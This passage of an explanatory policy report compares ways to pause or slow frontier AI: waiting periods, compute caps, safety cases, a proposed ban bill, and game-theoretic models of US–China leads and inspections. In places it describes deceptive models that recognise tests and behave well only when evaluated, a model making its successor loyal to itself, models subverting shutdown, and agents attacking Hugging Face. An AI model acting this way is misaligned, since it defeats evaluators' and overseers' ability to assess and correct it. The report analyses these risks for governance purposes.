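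The speed limit is a waiting period. Companies could not use a model with significantly greater capabilities to improve later frontier models for the first 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei wants to distinguish the ordinary ways companies have used AI for years, such as writing code to filter training data, from AI that builds its own successor with no human involvement or understanding. Because the waiting period depends on the model's age, regulators don't have to rank the uses in between by how dangerous they are, though they still have to tell AI research from other work.

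Anthropic is trying a shorter version. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and may lengthen the wait over time. It also postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then.

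Lifland estimated how much these measures would slow AI development, using two milestones. The first is an AI that matches top human researchers and so fully automates AI research, and the second is an AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
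| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The delay to the later milestone is longer because progress is faster by then, so a model of a given age is further behind. All these figures are medians of wide distributions. Lifland also generously assumes that the 60-to-90-day period starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Amodei's version covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company that improved its models in many small steps might rarely have to wait.

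Delaying pretraining by six weeks has much less effect. Lifland estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though this may be slightly too low. The company's other research continues during the delay, and the final training runs for released models account for only a small part of frontier companies' research spending.

The pretraining delay would therefore fail the empty-pause test. Its value to Anthropic came from the work people did in the meantime. The Straits Times reports that the company moved staff to security and monitoring and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That count is weak evidence of how much safer the company became, since it doesn't show how serious the issues were. Still, for someone who wants to buy time, two or three days is a poor measure of what the delay achieved.

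There is a stronger case that the 14-day wait helps avoid a dangerous period, because it restricts the use of new models to build their successors. But two weeks is too short to investigate a fault like Astra's poor work on safety tasks, which OpenAI still hadn't explained after eleven weeks. A 90-day wait would have lasted about two weeks longer than that. Lifland considers Anthropic's wait useful mainly as a start and as practice, and recommends a longer period than the 60 to 90 days in the essay.

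### Compute caps or safety cases

A government could pace AI development by limiting the compute used for capability research, or it could let each company keep developing models as long as it makes a convincing safety case. Amodei favours a version of the second approach, where the government could block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Lifland thinks caps on research compute are more promising.

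The AI Futures Project has changed its emphasis. In August it called the safety-based approach its best guess at the ideal system. One of its two reasons for preferring this approach to a constant compute cap is that a constant cap gains most of its extra time early, while AI is still fairly weak. The project would rather have the time later, when going too fast is more dangerous and smarter AI can help with alignment and governance.

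Slowing down isn't always the right response to a problem. If a company catches a model trying to make its successor loyal to the model itself, a compute cap would slow that model down but leave it in use. If the company instead had to justify its risk, it would have a reason to withdraw the model. It would also have a reason to choose safer but less efficient methods, such as using training algorithms that are ten times less efficient or avoiding long chains of reasoning that people can't interpret. Under a compute cap, a company would want to use its small research budget as efficiently as possible, even if the most efficient method was more dangerous.

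But safety cases depend on people being able to estimate the risk, which could be hard. Suppose, as an invented example, that assessors begin with a 20% suspicion that a model is hiding dangerous aims, and want to reduce this to 1% before letting the company use it widely. They need evidence that is about 25 times as likely from a safe model as from a deceptive one. If a deceptive model recognises a test half the time, behaves well when it does and misbehaves when it doesn't, a safe model is only twice as likely to pass, so a pass lowers the suspicion from 20% to about 11%.

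Five independent tests of this kind would be enough, but a model that recognises one test will probably recognise others like it. The example's recognition rate is about the same as Astra's, though this doesn't mean Astra has hidden aims.

Lifland still agrees with Amodei that the government should be able to block models, because trusting companies to weigh the public risks of their own products would be worse. Given the state of risk assessment, though, Lifland expects these decisions to be contested whatever the government does. Companies would pressure assessors to find their models safe. The AI Futures Project adds that assessors who look only at the next few months may do little to encourage long-term alignment research, and that a hostile government could use their judgements to punish a company it disliked. A compute cap applies to every company equally, and outsiders can more easily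 tell when a company has broken it.

Zvi has similar doubts about Amodei's checks on companies. He supports risk assessments and audits but worries that they will lack "teeth", because he can't see how to write a requirement that a determined company couldn't evade. He also thinks companies have not given embedded evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. A rule that depends on evaluators' risk estimates will be weak if they can't see enough.

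ChinaTalk points out that compute caps may slow AI less than one might expect, because each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the one before. If each step needed ten times as much, cutting a company's research compute by 90% would set it back one step. Regulators would have to measure capabilities as well as compute to find out whether a cap was working.

In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, Calero combines several limits, chosen by whether a danger would grow suddenly or gradually. A hard cap on a company's total research compute would address risks that could appear suddenly, such as misaligned AI or catastrophic misuse. Below the cap, a tax that rises with research compute would address harms that grow gradually as society struggles to adapt. A cap on the size of individual training runs would make both the total cap and the tax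 harder to evade. If the main worry is mass unemployment, Calero would tax the use of powerful AI, because jobs disappear when companies deploy a model, not when they train it.

The choice between compute caps and safety cases depends largely on who benefits when the evidence is unclear. Under a strict safety-case rule, a company with evidence as unclear as OpenAI's on Astra would have to wait. If assessors instead had to put a number on the risk, they would be guessing, and the company could argue that their guess was too high. With a compute cap, nobody has to decide how dangerous a model is, but the company with the safer model must slow down as much as the one with the more dangerous model.

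### Slowing down or stopping

People who prefer a slowdown to a halt argue that a halt builds up an overhang, while a slowdown keeps giving researchers somewhat better models to study and doesn't require anyone to choose the right moment to stop or restart. One proposal in an online discussion would slow AI development so that as much progress as AI made in 2025 takes five to ten years, and keep that pace until developers reach superintelligence.

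Others in the discussion replied that judging what speed is safe is as hard as judging when it is safe to end a pause. A halt is simpler, which makes it easier for a government to write into law and enforce. If researchers turned out to need better models, the government could end the halt and allow slow progress.

One participant thought AI development should proceed in steps, pausing after each one until people broadly agree that they understand the most powerful AI they have. The steps would have to be small, because a large one could take developers past the point where danger begins.

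In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a more general version of the problem. A regulator doesn't know whether a new technology is beneficial or harmful. In each period, a company decides how far to scale it up, and can't reverse earlier scaling. People can learn about the danger by scaling up, which risks harm, or by waiting, which delays the benefits. The company may know more than the regulator, and it is more willing to take risks than society would be because it doesn't bear all of the harm or gets a disproportionate share of the gains.

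The two economists recommend an "adaptive speed limit". The regulator works out how fast it would scale up the technology if it were in charge and had only its own information, then forbids the company from going faster. It raises or lowers the limit as evidence comes in. The company can go slower without penalty.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule gives society a better worst-case result, whatever the company knows and however much it likes risk. Because the company is keener on speed than society is, it will stay below the limit only when its private information makes caution attractive, and then society benefits from the caution too. They also prove that, if the technology can reach only a finite number of levels, the limit is the only rule with this worst-case result that the regulator would never have reason to replace partway through. A regulator that promised a fixed tax,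 for example, might later find that a different rule would work better.

The second proof is a reason to doubt taxes on research below a cap, such as the one Calero proposes. A tax would discourage a company from reaching the limit even when all the evidence suggested this was safe. But Koh and Sanguanmoo compare worst-case guarantees, and a government that knew roughly how much gradual harm a company was doing might still want to charge for it.

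Their model also covers buying time. A harmful technology can become safe while people work on safeguards, and scaling up the technology doesn't make this easier. Waiting therefore gives people more time both to learn about the danger and to reduce it. The best rule in the model is still a speed limit that takes both benefits into account.

This result doesn't settle whether governments should slow AI down or stop it, because a halt is a speed limit of zero, which a regulator would choose whenever its information made any further step look too dangerous. The result does count against a halt of fixed length that continues regardless of what people learn, and against a fixed pace chosen years in advance. Koh and Sanguanmoo don't say how low the limit should be, and their model leaves out competition because it has only one company.

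In June 2026, the month before agents attacked Hugging Face, they wrote that the 2023 call for a pause was premature in hindsight, because more powerful AI hadn't caused significant harm and continued scaling had taught people a great deal. The attack fits their model well, since it was a warning about the technology that people got by scaling it up.

A slowdown has a drawback for someone who wants to avoid a dangerous stage, because developers still enter the stage and stay in it longer. The slowdown still helps if they use the extra time well or if speed is what makes the stage dangerous. But if any use of AI to build its successors would be dangerous, a rule that lets companies do it with a 60-day delay doesn't avoid the danger.

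Lifland wants to pause as soon as possible, while Amodei rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Amodei also objects that AI has great benefits and that companies can build it safely. Those objections would apply even to a pause that included everyone, so Zvi wants Amodei to say whether such a pause would be desirable.

### Rules that apply only to dangerous research

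The Institute for Progress's plan would restrict less than any of the AI Futures Project's rules. Experts would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move people and compute from that research into spreading existing AI more widely, making models safer or making society more resilient.

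Some people doubt that AI will ever speed up AI research dramatically, and others expect it to happen soon. The Institute for Progress hopes that both groups can agree on a threshold, because the doubters expect nobody to cross it. Under its plan, government policies in the meantime should target only research that could lead to serious and irreversible harm, and should avoid putting careful companies and countries at a disadvantage.

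This plan could serve either reason for a pause. Stopping the risky research avoids the danger, and moving the resources into safety buys time. But a company could put all the resources into new products, which would do nothing for alignment. The Institute for Progress also leaves the hardest part, setting the thresholds, for later. A threshold on the speed of AI research would be especially difficult to enforce, since even METR's months of work with Anthropic's internal data produced only a wide range of estimates for the recent speedup.

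A bill that Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 is much stricter. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new federal regulator was running and had set clear rules and a process for reviewing models. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that companies would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, and that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill.

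The pause is meant to buy time for writing rules, not for alignment research. Like the funding pause on gain-of-function experiments, it would end when the government had a review process, whether or not researchers had learned how to make AI safe. After that, the permanent ban would cover the most dangerous systems.

The bill would also restrict particular capabilities. Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, a reprint of the sponsors' announcement, describes a Department of Artificial Intelligence that would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. Casar also lists developing biochemical weapons and developing new AI in place of humans. Anyone who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and a company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate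 death penalty".

A pause meant to avoid a danger would naturally ban dangerous abilities, but these are hard to separate from useful ones. A model that can find weaknesses in a rival's computers can also find them in its owner's, and Anthropic's 18,000 security fixes show how much of this work there is to do. Researchers who want to buy time would also want to study a model that resists shutdown before anyone removes that trait. A ban could exempt research in secure facilities, but companies would have to keep the dangerous models secure while studying them.

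Existing models may already have many of the traits the bill would ban. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that today's AI has them by the sponsors' own account. The sponsors' announcement does list hacking, creating new viruses and automated research as things AI can already do. This objection is strongest if the aim is to prevent a future danger. Someone who thinks the danger has already begun would see covering existing models as an advantage.

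The definition of superintelligence raises the same problem. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, includes systems that match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their announcement sets a much higher bar, describing a system that exceeds human performance across most domains. A company could argue that current models already match people at a broad range of tasks, so the choice of wording could decide whether the ban applied to existing products.

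Casar stressed to reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Banning only that would come close to what someone worried about automated AI research needs. The ban would have to define how much help from AI is too much, since Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code. Amodei's waiting period and the AI Futures Project's nine-month lag don't need such a definition because they restrict only the newest models.

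### Matching the restriction to the reason

The reason for a pause affects when it should start and end as well as what it should restrict, so a design that works for one reason can fail for another. A halt that gives all compute to customers and ends when a confrontation is over would be sensible for avoiding the confrontation, but would do little for alignment. The table separates a danger that passes by itself from a dangerous stage of development, because people have to learn something before they can go through the stage safely. It also includes danger from the speed of development, which calls for a slowdown that continues after any halt ends.

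| Reason | When to start | What to restrict | What to do with the freed compute | What should end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying time for safety research | When research will achieve most, with a margin for the danger arriving early | Capability research, while keeping existing models open to study | Give it to safety research | Another month of research is no longer worth the wait |
| Buying time for law and institutions | Early enough for governments to act before more dangerous models exist | Training and release of more capable models | Serve customers or do safety research | Rules are in force and regulators can apply them |
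| Avoiding a temporary danger, such as a confrontation between governments | Before the danger begins | Whatever development the danger makes riskier | Anything that isn't dangerous itself | A specific sign that the danger has passed |
| Avoiding a dangerous stage, such as AI taking over AI research | Before models can do the dangerous work | Use of the newest models to build their successors | Give it to safety research, since the stage will still be there afterwards | Evidence that developers can go through the stage safely |
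| Avoiding danger from speed | Before progress outruns people's ability to follow it | The pace, through waiting periods or caps on research compute | Serve customers and do safety research | No single end, since the limit rises as oversight improves |

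## How much time can a pause gain if rivals keep going?

A government can impose any of these restrictions on its own companies but not on another country's. If the United States halted frontier AI development and China did not, China would eventually overtake it. A halt by one country can therefore last only about as long as its lead, which is the number of months a rival would need to catch up.

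A lead over a rival gives a government limited time, which it can use to halt or slow AI development. It can gain more time by holding the rival back.

### How large the American lead is

The AI Futures Project estimates that American developers are four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped.

It would take that long because Chinese companies make much of their progress by training their models on the outputs of American models, a technique called distillation, and by using methods that American researchers discovered. If the Americans stopped, Chinese companies would soon have little left to copy.

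ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, compares this to a cyclist who rides behind the leader to avoid the wind. It reports Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months, and adds about two months because American companies often delay releasing their best models. It also reports an Institute for Progress estimate that the top American laboratories have 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones. That alone should put them about 13 months ahead, but distillation lets China recover about half of that lead. The 13 months is an estimate of how far behind China would be without distillation, which isn't quite the same as how long it would take to catch up after a halt.

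*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how copying affects a lead. It assumes that a follower advances partly through its own research and partly by copying, which closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month. If a follower is keeping pace six months behind the front-runner, and would need 12 months to catch up if the front-runner halted, copying must supply about 80% of the follower's progress.

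For example, a follower might be six units behind the front-runner, with both normally advancing one unit a month. The follower gains 0.8 of its monthly unit by copying and 0.2 through its own research. Once the front-runner halts, the gap shrinks, so the follower has less to copy each month. After six months it is still about 1.9 units behind and moving at less than half its old speed. Closing the rest takes another six months.

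The 80% figure is derived from the AI Futures Project's estimate of a year, so it isn't independent evidence for that estimate. If Chinese companies depended less on copying, the lead would be closer to six months.

The United States could lengthen its lead by making copying harder. In Gan's model, halving the rate of copying extends the lead from 12 months to about 15, while slowing the follower's own research by a quarter adds only a month and a half. ChinaTalk reports early evidence from Anthropic that safeguards such as hiding its models' full reasoning have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%. But customers can still see the code a model writes and the actions it takes, and resellers offer access to Claude through overseas proxies.

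### What a rival does to each reason for pausing

Rivals that keep going limit how much time a pause can gain. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could gain at most a year or so by acting alone, while an international agreement could gain years or even decades.

A slowdown can delay AI for longer than a halt can. The front-runner stays ahead as long as it advances at least as fast as the follower could through its own research. In Gan's fuller model, that is about 13% of the front-runner's full speed. Research speeds up less than proportionally with compute, so the front-runner could keep up this pace with less than 1% of its compute. Development that would take 18 months at full speed would then take 47 months. But the follower would catch up just as the front-runner finished, leaving no time to respond if anything went wrong.

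If a rival keeps going, one country's pause removes only part of the risk of a dangerous period. Suppose two countries would each run a 10% risk of causing a global catastrophe over the next year, or 19% together. If one of them stops, the risk is still 10%. It may be somewhat lower if the rival had been copying the country that stopped, since the rival would then slow down too.

Gan estimates the global risk under several policies, starting from the AI Futures Project's example in which full-speed development by one country carries a 75% risk. The results depend heavily on what happens when one country finishes, meaning it builds AI that is better than top experts at virtually everything. That country might be able to end the danger from its rival, for example by using its AI for defence. Otherwise the rival finishes its own development too, with the risk that involves.

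| Policy | Risk if the first country to finish ends the danger | Risk if both countries go on to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries race | 80% | 99% |
| Front-runner halts for 12 months and uses all its compute for customers | 71% | 96% |
| Front-runner halts for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Front-runner uses 5% of its compute for capability research and 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
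| Front-runner stays under a monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Front-runner uses only older models for AI research | 87% | 97% |
| Both countries halt for 24 months and do safety research | 7% | 79% |

A halt by the front-runner alone helps a great deal if the first country to finish ends the danger, but mostly because of the safety research. Without that research, the risk falls only from 80% to 71%. If both countries finish, the halt achieves little, because the follower's careless development is still to come. Gan assumes that the follower learns about safety at only half the front-runner's normal rate. If it learned just as fast, the 94% would fall to 62%.

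The risk ceiling and the rule about older models make things worse, though they would lower the front-runner's own risk if it had no rival. They slow it down most towards the end, when its models are most dangerous. The follower then catches up, and both countries run very dangerous models at once. Slowing down late, which the AI Futures Project prefers, therefore makes more sense when everyone does it than when a rival is racing.

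### Why an agreement gets harder to keep

In Gan's model, a mutual 12-month halt leaves a 27% risk, hardly better than the 29% when the front-runner halts alone. But a mutual halt can last longer. If the first country to finish ends the danger, a mutual halt of 24 months lowers the risk to 7%, and one of 36 months lowers it to 2.3%.

Each country would still be tempted to cheat. In Gan's model, two countries stop capability research but continue safety research, so the capability gap between them stays the same while their compute keeps doubling every six months. The later the follower starts a secret project, the more chips it has and the less time it needs to reach the front-runner's level. The front-runner's lead therefore shrinks from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two, even though both countries are obeying the agreement.

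Inspectors have to discover a secret project before it catches up. A year would be just enough time to find a project that began at the start of the pause, but one that began a year later would catch up in 8.6 months.

Gan then asks whether both countries would be willing to pay for good enough inspections. In an example with invented values, a mutual pause is worth 2.5 to each country, an undetected secret advance 3.2, an open race 1.0, and waiting while the other side advances 0.6. If inspectors discover cheating in time, the other country restarts and both race. At the start of the pause, a 32% chance of discovery is enough to deter cheating, because cheating is then worth 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as obeying.

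| Months into the pause | Lead | Monthly chance of discovery needed to deter cheating | Would both countries pay for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 3.1% | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 4.4% | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 5.2% | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 6.5% | No |

In Gan's model, each country's payoff is 1.5 higher if it pauses than if it races, so it won't accept inspections that cost more than that. Inspections reach that cost after 18.9 months, when the lead has fallen to about 6.9 months, so the agreement has a time limit.

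The deterrence is weaker than it sounds, because a follower that cheated anyway at the start would succeed 68% of the time. Even with the most expensive inspections that both countries would accept, it would succeed about half the time. At least with these values, a government that wanted to be confident of catching its rival would find the necessary inspections too expensive.

If inspections cost half as much, the agreement can hold until month 31.8 of a 36-month pause, by which point the pause would end before a secret project could catch up. If they cost twice as much, the agreement can't start. A slow response also shortens how long it can hold. If restarting development takes two months, the limit falls from 18.9 months to 10.9.

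Two countries can also make an agreement last longer by promising to do the same amount of safety research and checking that both do it. This makes a mutual pause safer, so each country gains more from it and has less reason to cheat. In Gan's example, the promise extends the agreement from 18.9 months to 25.5, and it is still worthwhile if checking the research makes inspections up to 27% more expensive. Safety research then becomes a way to hold the agreement together as well as a reason to pause.

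An agreement is harder to keep when the rivals are more evenly matched. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the front-runner could catch up in 4.4 months, so deterring it from breaking the agreement would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At the normal cost of inspections, no agreement between them could start. If China obtained many more chips, a pause would therefore be more necessary and harder to arrange.

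The dates depend on values Gan chose for illustration. With the risks from the 75% scenario, the agreement holds only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race looks so dangerous that the front-runner would rather let the other side cheat than restart, so its threat to restart isn't believable. If full-speed development carries a 25% risk, the agreement fails almost immediately, because avoiding a race is worth less to both countries. Gan also assumes that being overtaken during the pause is a decisive defeat, although the front-runner in the model could still finish first after restarting.

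The finding that the lead shrinks is more reliable than any of the dates, and it is a problem for the five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's Plan A. That pause is more than twice as long as the agreement lasts, even with matched safety research. The simplest remedy would be to limit the growth of compute, since in this model the lead shrinks only because compute grows. The proposal by Fithian, Holliday and others to stop making chips that can train frontier models would therefore help.

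Inspectors would also need to be able to detect violations. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* (2026), an opinion column in The New Indian Express, notes that the 1963 test ban covered nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but not underground, where other countries couldn't reliably detect them. From outside, a data centre training a new model looks the same as one answering users' questions. Under Plan A, each country would declare its compute, inspectors would count chips, and training would take place only in audited data centres. Gan's model includes the expense of inspections but leaves out the security risks, such as letting a rival see how a country's data centres work.

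### Whether pacing at home is enough

Amodei and Lifland disagree about whether the United States can make the risks very small without an agreement with China. Lifland reads Amodei as claiming that a domestic slowdown would probably be enough, though Amodei never quite says so. Lifland thinks many years are needed, which is far more than the American lead allows.

Amodei's September plan ends with an attempt to coordinate with China, in four stages that run from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. But he expects that "pacing within democracies will be limited by the lead" over authoritarian governments, as quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. That lead may be too short for the extra year or two he hopes for. One year would use up roughly the whole lead as the AI Futures Project estimates it, and two would require the United States to keep advancing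 slowly or to widen the lead.

Gan's results support Lifland. A 12-month halt by the front-runner leaves a 29% risk at best, and even a 15-month halt with copying cut in half leaves 18%. Neither is very small. Only the longer mutual pauses reduce the risk to a few percent.

But Gan's 75% comes from the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, so the model partly reflects his side's pessimism. If full-speed development carried a 10% risk and the rest of the model stayed the same, the 12-month halt would leave a risk of about 2.6%. Someone who already thinks AI is fairly safe could reasonably call that very small. However, this assumes that the danger ends once the first country finishes. If both countries finish, the risk after the same halt is about 19%. An optimist who wants to rely on domestic pacing therefore has to explain what the United States would do about Chinese AI after finishing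 first.

ChinaTalk is more hopeful about the United States acting alone. It argues that American limits on compute or automated research would shrink the country's lead but probably not erase it. If American companies held new models back from the public for longer, the lead might even grow, because Chinese companies would have less to copy. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States may not need an agreement in order to regulate. This is good evidence that the United States could slow down and keep some of its lead, but it doesn't show that the extra months would be enough to solve alignment.

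Lifland's plan also starts with an early American pause. The AI Futures Project thinks that China might follow because it too wants AI to be safe, and that rules already tried in the United States would be easier to turn into international ones.

Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, doubts that American politicians would ever feel far enough ahead to slow down. When people in Washington said they wanted a larger lead first, Qian asked how large, and nobody had a clear answer. They worry about China's engineers, electricity and data as well as its models. Qian argues that the first three matter much less than they seem to. For example, cheap electricity can't replace the advanced chips that China lacks, and of 100 leading Chinese-origin researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025. If Qian is right, widening the lead won't make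 a pause more likely, because politicians will still think it is too small.

### How governments have responded

Trump rejected a slowdown within days of Amodei's September essay. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that he argued the United States was ahead of China and had to stay there because "whoever wins AI wins". The House Speaker, Mike Johnson, said that a moratorium would make the country lose its competitive edge and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Neither man answers the argument that an uncontrolled AI might leave no winner.

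The Chinese response was just as hostile. Global Times, a state-backed newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China (The Straits Times, *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*, 2026). The complaint has some basis, because Amodei also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking machines, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to foreign data centres (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026). A later Global Times article, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), quotes Chinese experts who think both sides of the American debate over a slowdown want to contain China. But the same experts want major economies to coordinate more closely, so they object to the terms of a slowdown.

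The United States can pause for longer on its own if it widens its lead, but a wider lead could make an agreement harder to reach. In Gan's game, the agreement lasts 18.9 months if the front-runner expects half of the control over the future after an open race, 10.8 months if it expects 55%, and 2.9 months if it expects 60%. A follower that expects little from the agreement has more reason to cheat. Gan doesn't model whether a wider lead would shift these shares, but Chinese officials who see chip controls as containment probably think it would.

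The New Indian Express makes a similar criticism, citing a model of a two-country race from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In the model, when the front-runner would pause but the follower would use the pause to race, the follower changes course if it comes to see a catastrophe as more damaging, but not if its chip supply is cut. Yet Amodei's essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident information with Beijing.

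The two governments have since taken a small step in that direction. In September, around the time of Xi Jinping's state visit, the White House moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei praised. A hotline doesn't limit AI development or let inspectors into data centres, so it gains no time by itself. It could still help if reports of incidents like the attack on Hugging Face persuaded each government that the danger was real.

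On September 29, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, it commits companies to monitor their models, give an internal team the power to check those controls, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the process. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that nobody can enforce it in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it names no common auditor or standard way of testing.

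None of the accord's commitments restricts how fast companies may develop AI. Trump said at the signing that there would be a winner and a loser and probably no second place. The accord could still prepare for a pause, because almost every plan for enforcing one includes outside auditors with real access, and the text allows the commitments to be turned into law.

### Whether pacing protects the leading companies

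Many people suspect that the companies calling for a slowdown want to protect themselves. Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express answers with the economist George Stigler's argument that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. It adds that Anthropic is preparing a stock market listing that could value it at more than two trillion dollars, and that Amodei wants an antitrust exemption so that companies can agree on limits. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, mentions the view that the essay was "a marketing ploy" before the listing. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University linked Amodei's position to competition from cheap Chinese models, according to CoinGape's *China Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Plan as "Cold War Playbook"*.

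Amodei gave the critics some support when he wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If every company slows down together, today's leaders stay ahead, and antitrust law is meant to prevent this kind of agreement among competitors to develop products more slowly.

Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for its mission. It also accepted embedded evaluators before anyone required them, and is delaying its next model's pretraining. A company that slows down alone loses ground to competitors, so these steps are harder to explain as self-protection than a proposal that binds everyone. But Anthropic gives up fairly little by taking them, since Lifland estimates that the delay to pretraining sets it back by only a few days of progress.

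Companies have also profited from the argument for racing. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how technology firms have used the threat of China to seek government contracts and looser regulation. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. The chief executive of Scale AI, which sells data and services to AI developers and the military, ran a full-page advertisement headed "America Must Win the AI War" the day after attending Trump's inauguration. Financial interest therefore can't be a reason to dismiss only the case for slowing down.

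A rule's effect on competitors matters more than the motives of the people proposing it. A cap on each company's total research compute, such as the one Calero proposes, would constrain the largest companies most and let smaller ones catch up. A percentage cap would keep the companies with the most chips in front. Audits and safety cases that cost every company about the same would be a minor expense for Anthropic or OpenAI but a serious obstacle for a new competitor.
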